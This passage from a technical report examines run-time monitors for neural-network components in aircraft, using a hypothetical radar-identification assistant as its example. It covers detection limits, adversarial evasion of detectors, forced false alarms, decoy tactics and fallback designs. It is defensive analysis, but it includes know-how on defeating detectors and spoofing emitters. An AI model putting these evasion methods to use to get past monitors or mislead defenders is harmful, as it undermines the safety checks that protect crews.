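Other scores come from the model. The simplest is the highest softmax score, the "0.97 for Radar B" that the assistant reports. As the unrecorded radar showed, this score can be high even when no known radar fits well. The energy score is meant to avoid this problem:

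*E* = −ln Σ e^(*zⱼ*)

where *zⱼ* are the model's values for the known emitters. For the values 1, 2 and 6 in that example, the energy is −6.0. Subtracting 5 from each value raises it to −1.0 while the softmax score stays at 0.98, and the higher energy indicates that none of the known radars fits well.

A nearest-neighbour score adds up the distances from the new input to the most similar training examples, often ten of them. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it doesn't assume that the data form one compact cloud, but the aircraft has to store the examples. The distances are usually calculated from the model's internal values instead of the raw measurements. An alarm could therefore come from an unusual input or from a model that misreads an ordinary one, so Dario and colleagues would count this as a model monitor.

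Calibration, which adjusts a model's confidence to match its accuracy, doesn't solve the problem of new radars. In a calibrated model, about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, note that modern neural networks are often badly calibrated and that simply rescaling their confidence scores can help. But a model can learn to predict its own uncertainty only for data like its training data.

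### A flight test over an airfield

In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tested a domain monitor and a distribution monitor on the camera drone. In October 2022 they flew it over a German airfield to simulate an air taxi that must not land on people, using mannequins in place of people.

The model's domain covered altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10° of vertical. Six of the twelve flights broke these limits on purpose, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45°. The researchers labelled 587 of the 6,993 images by hand and compared the model's performance on all of them with its performance inside the domain:

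| | All flights | Inside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of detections that were correct) | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Recall (share of mannequins that the model found) | 0.51 | 0.87 |

The written limits clearly separated conditions where the model worked well from those where it often failed. The size of the improvement is less informative because it depends on how many bad flights the team chose to include. The comparison also does not measure how many correct detections the filter would have discarded.

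On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the images. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera vertical, within the limits for altitude, speed and camera angle. The distribution monitor measured brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, the variety of grey tones) and the amount of edges in each image. The first three hardly changed, but the edge measure fell to at most 0.01 in the blurred images, compared with at least 0.1 in all the others.

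So a distribution monitor can detect a problem that the written ranges miss. But it would have missed the tape if the researchers had measured only the first three properties. The researchers also chose the tape themselves, and no opponent searched for a disturbance that would leave all four properties unchanged.

### What monitoring costs during landing

Dario and colleagues measured the drawbacks of monitoring as well as the benefits. Their model finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 others, which showed 79 runways that were not in the training data. By a strict standard, it was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

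They added one monitor of each type. The domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the limits of a normal approach. The distribution monitor used the same four image properties as the drone. The model monitor recorded the ranges of internal values that accompanied correct answers in training, and rejected answers whose values lay outside them. The paper gives the results as shares of all images. Dividing them by the shares of wrong and right answers shows how well each monitor separated the two:

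| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | 23% | 20% |
| Distribution | 20% | 19% |
| Model | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The domain and distribution monitors barely outperformed chance on these images. Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of all images and stopped 48% of the errors, while rejecting the same share at random would have stopped about 41%. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their separate benefits nearly add up, but this is weak evidence, since the benefits of three random filters would nearly add up too.

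The domain monitor is meant to detect images from outside the normal approach, not to predict the model's errors. A regulator would want the system to reject such an image even if the model happens to read it correctly, because the test results don't cover it. But the monitor greatly reduces availability, and Dario and colleagues themselves consider what remains insufficient for safety-critical systems.

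They then corrupted the test images with excess brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The aircraft's position data stayed the same, so the domain monitor could not detect the corruption. The distribution monitor rejected almost every noisy image, even at the lowest strength, where the model was still right 68% of the time. But it missed about 84% of the model's errors under one kind of blur at medium strength. The model monitor stopped only about 6% of the errors under the strongest noise. These disturbances imitate weather and sensor faults, and again no opponent chose them.

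### Comparing independent sources

A plausibility check is stronger if it uses information the model never received. Cima and colleagues describe an experimental system that taxis an aircraft along the centreline of a runway with the help of a neural network. A monitor stops the aircraft in any of three cases:

- Satellite and inertial navigation show that it has strayed too far from the line.
- A conventional image-processing program disagrees with the network about where the line is.
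- An autoencoder finds the image unfamiliar. This is a second network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, which tends to work badly for images unlike its training data.

The system's developers did not trust the autoencoder enough to make safety depend on it. The other two checks are easier to justify because they test the same thing in different ways.

Taxiing suits run-time monitoring because a stationary aircraft is usually safe and other instruments can measure its position. Cima and colleagues doubt that the approach works in general. For example, a monitor for a system that detects other aircraft might have to detect other aircraft itself. If it could do so reliably, the developers would do better to build that ability into the main system. Even a perfect monitor would reveal failures without making the function work more often.

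They also treat distribution monitoring as a statistical test that can show an image is abnormal but can't show it is normal, because an image that looks normal in the few properties measured may still be abnormal in another. They therefore want developers to estimate how often their monitor would miss an unfamiliar input, and to develop the network and its monitor to the same high standard.

This criticism applies to the radar assistant, because a monitor that could always recognise a misidentified radar would be a better radar identifier than the assistant. A simpler independent check might compare the emitter's position with a map. If the assistant reports a ship's navigation radar and the bearings cross 80 kilometres inland, the identification or the position is wrong, or both are.

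Combining independent checks also reduces false alarms. Suppose two monitors each have a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 95%, and the system raises an alarm only when both do. If their errors are independent, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.25%, while the detection rate falls only to about 90%. The reduction in false alarms is smaller when errors are correlated, as they often are for two sensors that share an antenna or are obscured by the same cloud.

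### Recognising emitters that are not in the library

Open-set recognition lets a classifier label an input "unknown". *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025), on radio signals from drones, defines the task as naming the known classes correctly while assigning every class absent from training to "unknown". Developers often do this by combining an ordinary classifier with a threshold on one of the scores described above.

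Much of the research concerns specific emitter identification, which tries to recognise an individual transmitter by small flaws in its hardware. This method would distinguish one Radar B from another, whereas the invented assistant only has to distinguish Radar B from Radar C. It could help detect decoys, because a transmitter on a truck can copy Radar B's pulses but has different flaws. However, a real battery whose transmitter nobody has recorded would also fail to match.

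*Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* (2025) includes spoofed and adversarial sources among the unknown emitters that a detector should find, but only if their features differ from those of known emitters. This excludes a spoofed source whose features closely match a known emitter's.

Public radar data for such work are scarce. For *BladeSEI*, White, Jones and colleagues (2026) recorded pulses from 12 programmable radios that stood in for radars. They used four receiver channels and three sessions over two days, and changed the transmitters' temperature in one session. The data set lets researchers test whether a method still works on another channel or another day, which matters to an air force that wants to install one model on a hundred aircraft. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026) notes that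 researchers have tested most open-set methods on the same receiver or under small changes, and the thresholds may become unreliable on a new receiver.

A test on ships gives a better idea of the performance to expect. Ships broadcast their position and identity by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), but nothing in the message proves who sent it. Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, recorded these messages at the Istanbul Strait over 13 days in September 2026. They trained a network to recognise 35 ships by their transmitters and, at least ten days later, tested whether it could tell those ships from 31 others.

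The reported metric is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unknown ship gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen known one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Score | AUROC after at least ten days |
|---|---|
| Energy, single message | 0.810 |
| Softmax, single message | 0.843 |
| Nearest neighbours, single message | 0.899 |
| Nearest neighbours, up to 50 messages | 0.956 |

Energy did worse than softmax here, despite its theoretical advantage. Developers evidently have to compare scores on their own data.

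The unknown class consisted of ordinary ships that the researchers had left out of training, and their crews presumably did not know about the test. The researchers also simulated impostors by letting each known ship claim another known ship's identity. The open-set test had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on these impostors, because their hardware was in the training data. When the researchers compared each message only with recordings of the ship it claimed to come from, the AUROC rose to 0.991.

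A radar pulse doesn't identify its transmitter, but the place it comes from can suggest which transmitter to expect. If intelligence has recorded a particular missile battery on a hill, the assistant could check whether the signal from that hill comes from the same transmitter. This would expose a decoy left behind after the battery had moved, unless the enemy can also imitate the transmitter's hardware flaws, which Abdul Razak and colleagues did not test.

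### Accumulating evidence over time

The improvement from 0.899 to 0.956 came from combining messages. The method is called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. For each message, the program first calculates *p*, the share of ordinary messages, recorded earlier and kept out of training, that had an even larger nearest-neighbour distance. It then updates a running total *g*:

*g* = max(0, previous *g* + ln(0.095 / *p*))

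A message stranger than 99% of ordinary ones has a *p* of 0.01 and adds 2.25 to the total, *g*. A typical message has a *p* of 0.5 and subtracts 1.66. *g* cannot fall below zero, so a long run of ordinary messages can't build up a negative total that would delay a later alarm. The alarm sounds when *g* reaches a threshold, which was about 37 in the main test. Messages from unknown ships added 2.22 on average, which implies an alarm after about 17 messages. The measured median was 16.4 messages, or between half a minute and three minutes of traffic.

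Such a delay would probably be acceptable for the radar assistant. At one score per second, 17 scores take 17 seconds, and an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers about 4 kilometres in that time. The emitter in the original example was 60 kilometres away and its missiles reached 40, so most of the 20-kilometre margin would remain. The delay would matter much more if the radar first switched on when the aircraft was already within missile range.

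The threshold also becomes less reliable over time because the transmitters' characteristics drift. Abdul Razak and colleagues set a threshold that gave 5% false alarms at the start but 20.9% ten days later. They reset it using the first few hours of new traffic from known ships, which brought false alarms down to 5.3% while the system still detected 88.8% of unknown ships. A port can do this easily, but an air force would need fresh recordings of enemy radars that it knows to be genuine.

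### False alarms over a whole sortie

A false-alarm rate of 5% is common in research papers but far too high for a cockpit. An assistant's monitor that produces one score a second produces 7,200 in a two-hour flight. At 5%, 360 of them are false alarms, or one every 20 seconds. To limit false alarms to one per flight, the rate must be 1/7,200, or about 0.014%.

Lowering the rate means raising the threshold, which also reduces detection. Suppose the scores inside and outside the domain follow normal distributions with the same spread:

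1. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations above the average score inside the domain.
2. If the monitor detects 95% of outside inputs at this setting, their average must be another 1.645 standard deviations higher, at 3.29.
3. For a rate of 0.014%, the threshold moves up to 3.63.
4. The threshold is now 0.34 standard deviations above the average outside input, so the monitor detects only about 37% of them.

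A monitor that seemed excellent in the paper would thus miss nearly two in three unfamiliar inputs. The ship detector's measured results show a similar pattern. With thresholds chosen afterwards to suit the test data, it found 85.3% of unknown ships at a 5% false-alarm rate, 74.0% at 2% and 63.7% at 1%. The normal model, fitted only to the 5% result, predicts 74% at 2% and 64% at 1%.

Accumulating evidence helps here, because the ship detector makes only one decision per 50 messages. A two-hour flight with one score a second has 144 such blocks, so a limit of one false alarm per sortie allows a false-alarm rate of 0.7% per block. Under the same normal model, detection would then be about 59% for a single emitter. If the assistant tracks 20 emitters at once, the permitted false-alarm rate falls to 0.035% and detection to about 24%. These figures extrapolate from ships to radars and go beyond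 what Abdul Razak and colleagues could measure, since even their 1% figure is based on about five false alarms.

All these calculations except the expected number of alarms depend on an assumption about how scores relate over time, and in practice successive scores are correlated. A signal that looks odd because the aircraft is banking will probably still look odd a second later. At a 5% rate, the expected number of flagged scores is still 360, but they come in clusters. If each cluster lasts 20 seconds, the pilot experiences 18 episodes instead of 360 separate alarms. A limit of one episode per sortie would then allow a rate of about 0.28% per score, and at that rate the monitor in the calculation detects about 70% of outside inputs instead of 37%.

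Correlation also has a drawback, because misses cluster too. If the monitor misses an unfamiliar radar in one second, it will probably miss it in the next, so the extra scores add little evidence. When neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.9 that fades steadily with time, averaging 50 scores gives only about as much information as averaging three independent ones. Cima and colleagues expect long runs of errors particularly where a model had little training data, which is also where a monitor is most needed.

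False-alarm guarantees that depend on independent scores can fail badly. According to the theory behind the ship detector, one threshold should have given an average of at least 21,000 messages between false alarms, provided that the scores were independent and did not drift. The researchers measured about 108. They attribute the gap to drift over the ten days, but correlated scores also violate the theory's assumptions.

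The safest measurement is to run the monitor on complete recorded flights and count alarms per hour, but this takes a great deal of data. Abdul Razak and colleagues had 30 hours of test recordings and consider that too little to measure very low rates. At one false alarm per two-hour sortie, 30 hours would contain only about 15 false alarms.

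## Limits of detection against an enemy who adapts

The monitors described so far were tested against fog, tape on a lens and ships whose crews presumably did not know about the test. An enemy who suspects that an aircraft carries a monitor can shape his signals to get past it or to set it off. Any monitor's performance against him has a mathematical limit, and in experiments most detectors have done far worse against signals shaped this way than on ordinary test data.

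### A ceiling on the detection rate

Suppose the enemy builds transmitters that imitate the invented Radar B. Genuine signals follow a probability distribution *P*, and the imitations follow a distribution *Q*. Any monitor raises an alarm on some set *A* of the possible measurements. Its false-alarm rate *a* is *P*(*A*), and its detection rate, here the share of imitations it flags, is *Q*(*A*).

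The total variation distance *d* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set:

*d* = max |*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. It follows that

*Q*(*A*) = *P*(*A*) + [*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*)] ≤ *a* + *d*

When the distance *d* is 0.1 and the false-alarm rate is 1%, a monitor that looks at a signal once can therefore detect at most 11% of the imitations. This holds even if the developers know both distributions exactly. A larger network using the same measurements may get closer to this limit but cannot exceed it. For a perfect copy, *d* is 0, and the monitor flags decoys no more often than it flags real batteries.

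Many monitors cannot reach the ceiling. In an illustrative case, two decoys are both at a distance of 0.1 from the real radar, Radar B. The first has a fault that puts a tenth of its pulse trains on a frequency Radar B never uses. A monitor can flag exactly those trains and detect 10% of the decoy's signals without any false alarms. The second sends unusually long pulses in 30% of its trains, while Radar B does so in 20%. To keep false alarms at 1%, the monitor can flag only one in twenty of the trains with long pulses, so it detects 1.5% of the decoy's signals. An enemy would therefore benefit more from a decoy with frequent small errors than from one with occasional large errors.

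### Repeated looks and new sensors

More looks help if they are independent. The distance between *n* independent looks at a decoy and *n* at the real radar is at most

1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

For twenty looks at a distance of 0.1 this is 0.88, so the ceiling rises from 11% to about 89%. The detection rate for the faulty decoy nearly reaches that ceiling, because twenty trains all avoid the wrong frequency only 12% of the time. For the decoy with long pulses, the monitor has to count the long-pulse trains. If it raises an alarm at nine or more out of twenty, it flags a real Radar B about 1% of the time and the decoy about 11% of the time. Detecting 89% of these decoys would take roughly 220 looks.

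Looks at one decoy are seldom independent, because they share a transmitter, an antenna and a path through the air. Suppose the wrong frequency comes from a bad component in one decoy out of ten, and the other nine never make the mistake. Twenty looks at the same decoy then provide no more information than one, and the ceiling on detection stays at 11%. If the looks are partly dependent, the ceiling falls between those for one look and for twenty independent looks. In the earlier example of correlated scores, 50 scores carried about as much information as three independent ones. Three independent looks, each with a distance of 0.1, have a ceiling of 28%.

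A new sensor helps by increasing the distance itself. In the earlier decoy example, an infrared sensor found a hot generator at 90% of the batteries and 20% of the decoys. The distance in heat is therefore 0.7, even if the decoys copy the radar pulses perfectly. A monitor that flags every cold emitter has a false-alarm rate of 10% and a detection rate of 80%, which is the ceiling for that false-alarm rate. However, the enemy can reduce this distance too, by putting heaters beside the decoys.

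### When detection can be learned

If a wartime radar mode's signals never overlap with ordinary ones, *d* is 1 and the ceiling does not limit detection. Detecting the mode is still difficult because the developers have no recordings of it and must train the monitor on ordinary signals alone.

Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), worked out when this is possible. They consider pairs of distributions, one for ordinary inputs and one for outside inputs. Detection is learnable for a collection of such pairs if a single training method, given only ordinary examples, comes ever closer to the best available detector as the examples increase. It must do so at a rate that holds for every pair in the collection. The answer depends on what the developers may assume:

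| Assumption about the inputs | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Ordinary and outside inputs never overlap | For common neural-network detectors, only if the number of possible inputs is finite |
| Only finitely many ordinary distributions are possible, within a bounded range of inputs | Only if, for each of them, one detector is close to the best both on ordinary inputs and on every outside distribution that may occur with it |
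| A gap of at least a fixed size separates ordinary from outside inputs | Yes, with a suitable model and a bounded range of inputs |

The surprising result in the second row arises because recordings are always finite. They leave gaps, and the data don't show whether a reading in a gap comes from the real radar or from something else. A digital receiver technically satisfies the condition because its possible readings are finite, but a thousand levels for each of the assistant's four quantities make a trillion combinations, far too many for developers to record.

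A later version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, the ranking measure used in the ship test. AUROC does not depend on any one threshold, so choosing a better threshold would not remove the obstacle. The paper concludes that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition by asking whether a method could succeed eventually, even if nobody could say in advance how many examples it would need. A lack of overlap between ordinary and out-of-distribution inputs is still not enough on its own, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. A gap of known size between them is enough, and if the ordinary inputs also lie within a region of limited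 size, developers can calculate the number of examples beforehand. Sufficiently smooth probability distributions give the same result without a gap.

If the gap between a radar's genuine signals and all others is known, the monitor can accept any signal closer to a recording than that gap and reject everything else. For example, if other emitters always stay at least 20 microseconds away from Radar B's range of pulse intervals (an illustrative figure), the monitor will reject an interval of 550 microseconds and, with enough recordings, accept nearly every genuine signal. It is reasonable to assume such a gap for many unrecorded radars, whose designers chose their pulses for reasons unrelated to Radar B, but not for a counterfeit, because its builder is trying to close the gap.

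Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do better in practice than the theory predicts because real data have convenient properties and tests use average cases. That is reassuring for civil aviation, but an enemy can choose cases that aren't average. Dario and colleagues point out that a model can be right on an unfamiliar input and wrong on a familiar one, so even perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs wouldn't catch every mistake.

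### Detectors as targets

Researchers have repeatedly built detectors that worked until an attacker took them into account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten methods for detecting adversarial images. It considered attackers who did not know about the detector, attackers who knew how its developers had trained it, and attackers who knew all its parameters.

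All ten detection methods failed against attackers who knew exactly how they worked and targeted them. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector caught 98.5% of adversarial images of handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. When the attacker targeted it, every attack succeeded, with only about 10% more distortion of the images. Attackers without the detector's parameters could also succeed by developing their attacks on a substitute they had trained.

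Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting a disturbed input is almost as hard as classifying it correctly, even though detection looks easier. A detector that withstands changes up to a size *ε* can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes up to *ε*/2.

The invented radars show where the factor of two comes from. Radar B's intervals end at 500 microseconds and Radar C's begin at 600. If a monitor flags everything in between, neither radar can pass for the other by changing its interval by less than 100 microseconds. A classifier that assigns each signal to the nearer radar is sure to be right only if the change is less than 50 microseconds.

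In the proof, an attacker has altered an input by at most *ε*/2. The classifier searches within *ε*/2 of the altered input for any input that the detector accepts. The search will find one, because the original qualifies. Any input it finds is within *ε* of the original, where a robust detector accepts only inputs that it identifies correctly. This search would take far too long for a real neural network, but it needs no additional training data.

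Tramèr used the result to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed performance implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. This is a strong reason to doubt the claims, though it doesn't prove them false. Later tests completely broke many of the detectors.

These studies concerned adversarial inputs. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, tested detectors of unfamiliar images. They let the attacker change each pixel by up to 3% of its range, with full knowledge of the detector. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, for detectors trained on a standard set of small photographs:

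| Detector | No attack | Ordinary images altered to look unfamiliar | Unfamiliar images altered to look ordinary | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large image model, Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Large image model, softmax score | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| ATOM, trained to resist evasion | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ATD, the researchers' own | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

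A value of 0.000 means that the detector rated nearly every unfamiliar image as more ordinary than nearly every ordinary one. The last column is a harsh test, because the attacker alters both kinds of image at once. But the detector with the best score in normal conditions also scored worse than guessing when the attacker altered only one kind. ATD scored much better under attack because its developers had trained it on altered images of both kinds, which slightly reduced its performance in normal conditions.

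More recent work shows progress, but not always against attackers who target the detector. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals from the same classifier: the energy score, how close the decision was, and how stable the answer is when the image is flipped or cropped. On four large image models, the combination had a higher average AUROC than 15 existing methods against attacks aimed only at the classifier. Several of those methods did little better than guessing on at least one of the models. Gursoy and Mansard note that the attacks did not adapt to the detector, so the results cannot show how TriScore would perform against an enemy who does.

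*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents a detector called ROSS. It adds random noise to several copies of the input, takes the median of their scores, and gives a bonus to familiar-looking inputs whose scores stay stable. The paper reports improvements of up to 40 AUROC points over earlier methods under attack. Adding more noise makes the detector more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. Given how earlier defences fared, other researchers' attempts to break ROSS will be more informative than its developers' tests.

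### Certified detection and its cost

A mathematical proof can end the cycle of defence and attack, within limits. For some classifiers, a program can prove that no change smaller than a certain size would alter the answer for a given input. Tramèr describes how to turn such a classifier into a detector, which accepts an input if the proof succeeds and rejects it otherwise. An attacker then cannot get a wrong answer accepted by making a small enough change to an input that the classifier handles robustly.

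A certified detector rejects ordinary inputs that lie too close to a decision boundary, as well as safe inputs for which the program can't find a proof. Suppose, for illustration, that the radar assistant identifies 95% of ordinary signals correctly, but the proof succeeds for only 70%. The certified detector then rejects 30% of ordinary signals. A limit of one false alarm per sortie would allow it to reject only about 0.014%. Better proof methods can prevent only some of these rejections. Tramèr compared one certified detector's provable error rate with the rate his theorem predicts from the best certified classifier, and found them within 3% of each other, so adding an option to reject inputs had not made the problem much easier.

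The proof also covers only small changes. A decoy that perfectly copies Radar B involves no change, so the detector accepts it. A wartime mode may be far from every recorded signal, and the proof can still succeed there, but it shows only that the model would give the same wrong answer to all similar signals. Certification therefore addresses adversarial inputs, but not counterfeit or unfamiliar ones. Even for adversarial inputs, someone has to set the limit on what counts as a small change. A few microseconds makes sense for measurement noise, but a radar crew may be able to change its pulse interval by much more.

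### Forced alarms

An enemy may prefer to set off the monitor, since enough alarms could make the crew switch off the assistant without his having to deceive it. Zhang and colleagues describe, but did not study, a similar military tactic in which decoys waste analysts' time until the analysts have to ignore the AI. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) reported that leading detectors could fail catastrophically both when attackers disguised inputs from outside the training distribution and when they altered ordinary ones.

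A detector that resists evasion may still be vulnerable to forced alarms. ATOM's developers designed it to resist only evasion. On a second, harder set of photographs, its AUROC was 0.728 when attackers disguised unfamiliar images but fell to 0.089 when they altered ordinary ones. Stoica and colleagues found that two other detectors each resisted attacks in one direction but remained vulnerable in the other.

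The threshold makes the conflict easy to calculate. In the earlier model of a monitor's scores, ordinary inputs average 0 and outside inputs 3.29, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the enemy can shift any score by 2 in either direction (illustrative):

| | Threshold 3.63 | Threshold 1.645 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms without interference | 0.014% | 5% |
| Alarms when the enemy raises ordinary scores | 5% | 64% |
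| Detection without interference | 37% | 95% |
| Detection when the enemy lowers outside scores | 1% | 36% |

Lowering the threshold makes evasion harder, as the last row shows, but it also lets the enemy trigger an alarm on most ordinary signals. Combining monitors involves the same tradeoff. If an alarm requires two monitors to agree, the enemy can evade detection by fooling either one, but if one monitor is enough, he can trigger an alarm through either.

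Developers must also decide what the monitor should do with an ordinary input that the enemy has slightly altered. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises earlier studies for treating such inputs as out-of-distribution. If the assistant would still identify the altered signal correctly, rejecting it only helps the enemy. A monitor that rejects any input with signs of tampering is therefore easy to exploit, because the enemy can trigger a rejection without fooling the classifier.

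The easiest way for an enemy to force an alarm is to put a transmitter on a truck and send pulses that match no known radar, which requires no knowledge of the monitor. Better detection can't solve this, because the alarm is correct. The signal is outside the domain, and a better monitor will flag it more reliably. Designers can limit the damage by having the monitor reject individual pulse trains instead of switching off the whole assistant, so that a strange signal to the north doesn't stop the assistant from identifying a radar to the south.

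### Physical limits on the enemy

Most of these attacks took place on a computer, and the printed patches on the Jeep showed how much an attack can weaken when it is delivered physically. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated radar images, metal reflectors had no measurable effect when scattered at random in the scene instead of placed on vehicles. An attack that needs precise placement is much harder to carry out in the field.

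The enemy also learns slowly from watching aircraft. Suppose aircraft turn away from one version of a decoy 60% of the time and from a better version 80% of the time. By the usual statistical standards, the enemy needs about 80 overflights of each version to tell which is better. He can act on weaker evidence, but he cannot run the thousands of trials that a computer attack may use.

The attacker's lack of access also helped the defender in one of the tests by Azizmalayeri and colleagues. When they used attacks designed against other detectors, ATD's AUROC stayed at 0.865 or above even with both kinds of image altered, compared with 0.693 for attacks designed against ATD itself. This is encouraging, but ATD was already unusually robust, and Carlini and Wagner's attackers often succeeded by designing their attacks against a substitute model.

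Attempts to make the model harder to copy can backfire. Zhang and colleagues considered keeping spare models, each trained on a separate part of the data, so that an air force could replace a stolen one. With three models, accuracy under attack by an enemy without inside knowledge was 10% to 12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. Scrambling the pixels before classification made attacks much less effective but reduced accuracy by 20%.

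Physical limits are a good reason to discount the worst laboratory results for adversarial inputs. These limits offer much less protection against good copies and strange signals from a truck, because the enemy can make both without learning anything about the monitor.

### Error rates without a fixed distribution

Another reply accepts that the enemy will change the distribution and adjusts the system as he does. Conformal methods let a classifier answer with a set of names, such as "Radar B or Radar C", and make the set large enough to omit the right name no more often than a chosen rate *α*. The basic version assumes that future signals resemble the ones used to set it up. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, replaces this assumption with a correction after every answer:

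*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − *e*ₜ)

Here *α*ₜ is the system's current target error rate, *γ* is a step size, and *e*ₜ is 1 if the last set omitted the right name and 0 otherwise. After an error, *α*ₜ falls and the next set tends to be larger. After a correct answer, *α*ₜ rises slightly.

Adding up the corrections over *T* answers shows that the average error rate differs from *α* by (*α*₁ − *α*ₜ₊₁)/(*γT*), where the last *α*ₜ₊₁ is the value after answer *T*. The value cannot drift far. Below 0 the set contains every name and can't be wrong, and above 1 it is empty and must be wrong, so the next correction pushes the value back. The difference is therefore at most

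(1 + *γ*) / (*γT*)

The bound on the error rate holds for any sequence of signals, including one chosen by an enemy. With a target error rate *α* of 5%, a step size *γ* of 0.05 and 7,200 answers in a two-hour flight, the error rate over the flight is certain to lie between 4.7% and 5.3%.

This guarantee covers only the average error rate. An enemy could first send 200 signals that are easy to identify, which would raise *α*ₜ by 0.5 and make the sets smaller. The enemy could then cause about a dozen errors in a row, perhaps during the few seconds that matter, without breaking the guarantee. The enemy could also keep the sets so large that the usual answer is "Radar A, B or C", which is correct but useless to a pilot. If the signal comes from a radar nobody has recorded, even a set containing every name is wrong unless "unknown" is one of them.

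The greatest difficulty is that the correction requires learning afterwards whether a signal was real. A pilot who turns away from a suspected missile battery usually doesn't find out. Intelligence may settle some cases days later, but these won't be a representative sample, because a battery that fires is easier to confirm than a decoy that stays silent. Even after the war in Kosovo, NATO's investigators could not confirm about a third of the reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. If the air force learns the truth about only 100 signals, the guarantee covers only those signals, and their error rate may differ from the target by as much as 21 percentage points.

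## What the aircraft and pilot do after an alarm

When a run-time monitor rejects the assistant's answer, the aircraft is still flying towards the radar and somebody has to decide whether to turn. The fallback is what the aircraft or pilot does then instead of relying on the learned component. Without a fallback, an alarm gives the crew reason to doubt the answer but leaves them with no planned response.

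### The civil fallback

EASA allows a fallback as safety risk mitigation. A monitor checks the component's output, makes the system passive if the output looks wrong, and switches the task to a traditional backup. The user may also get a switch to turn the function off, so that wrong outputs don't become a distraction. EASA accepts these measures only to compensate for gaps in learning assurance and explainability, not to replace a missing safety assessment or security analysis.

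The plan works if a person or another system can take over in time and the aircraft can reach a safer state. For a car, that state is usually a stop at the roadside, which the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that helicopters can also come to rest, while an aeroplane can fly a holding circle in clear airspace.

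An aircraft that holds in a circle over hostile territory may be within missile range. Flying home is safer for the crew, but it takes the aircraft out of the fight, as the enemy wanted, and other aircraft may depend on it.

The enemy can also choose when the alarm sounds. Suppose the aircraft flies straight at a Radar B at 250 metres per second, and its missiles reach 40 kilometres. A level turn has a radius of

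*R* = *V*² / (*g* tan *φ*)

where *V* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *φ* is the bank angle. At 60° of bank the radius is about 3.7 kilometres, so the pilot must start turning about 43.5 kilometres from the radar to stay out of range. If the monitor rejects the signal at 60 kilometres, the pilot has about 66 seconds to decide. If the enemy forces the alarm at 45 kilometres, the pilot has six.

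Losing the assistant after an alarm is itself a hazard, because a pilot who has relied on it to sort 20 emitters suddenly has to sort them alone, with less recent practice than a pilot who never had an assistant.

### Monitor, switch and trusted backup

Run-time assurance is the most developed form of fallback for aircraft. It lets an untrusted function operate while simpler, trusted software enforces the safety limits. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, sets out an architecture for it. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the design as it stood in draft:

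1. An input manager checks the incoming data for consistency before the trusted parts use them.
2. The complex function, such as a neural network, produces a command.
3. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, or the command itself, with a trigger threshold.
4. If the threshold is crossed, a switch disconnects the complex function and connects a recovery function.
5. The designers may let the complex function resume once the aircraft is back in its normal region.

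The threshold must be set inside the actual limit, because an aircraft can be within its limits and still be certain to break them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. An aircraft descending at 100 metres per second that can accelerate upwards at 40 metres per second squared needs 100² / (2 × 40), or 125 metres, to stop descending. It needs more if it must first roll level.

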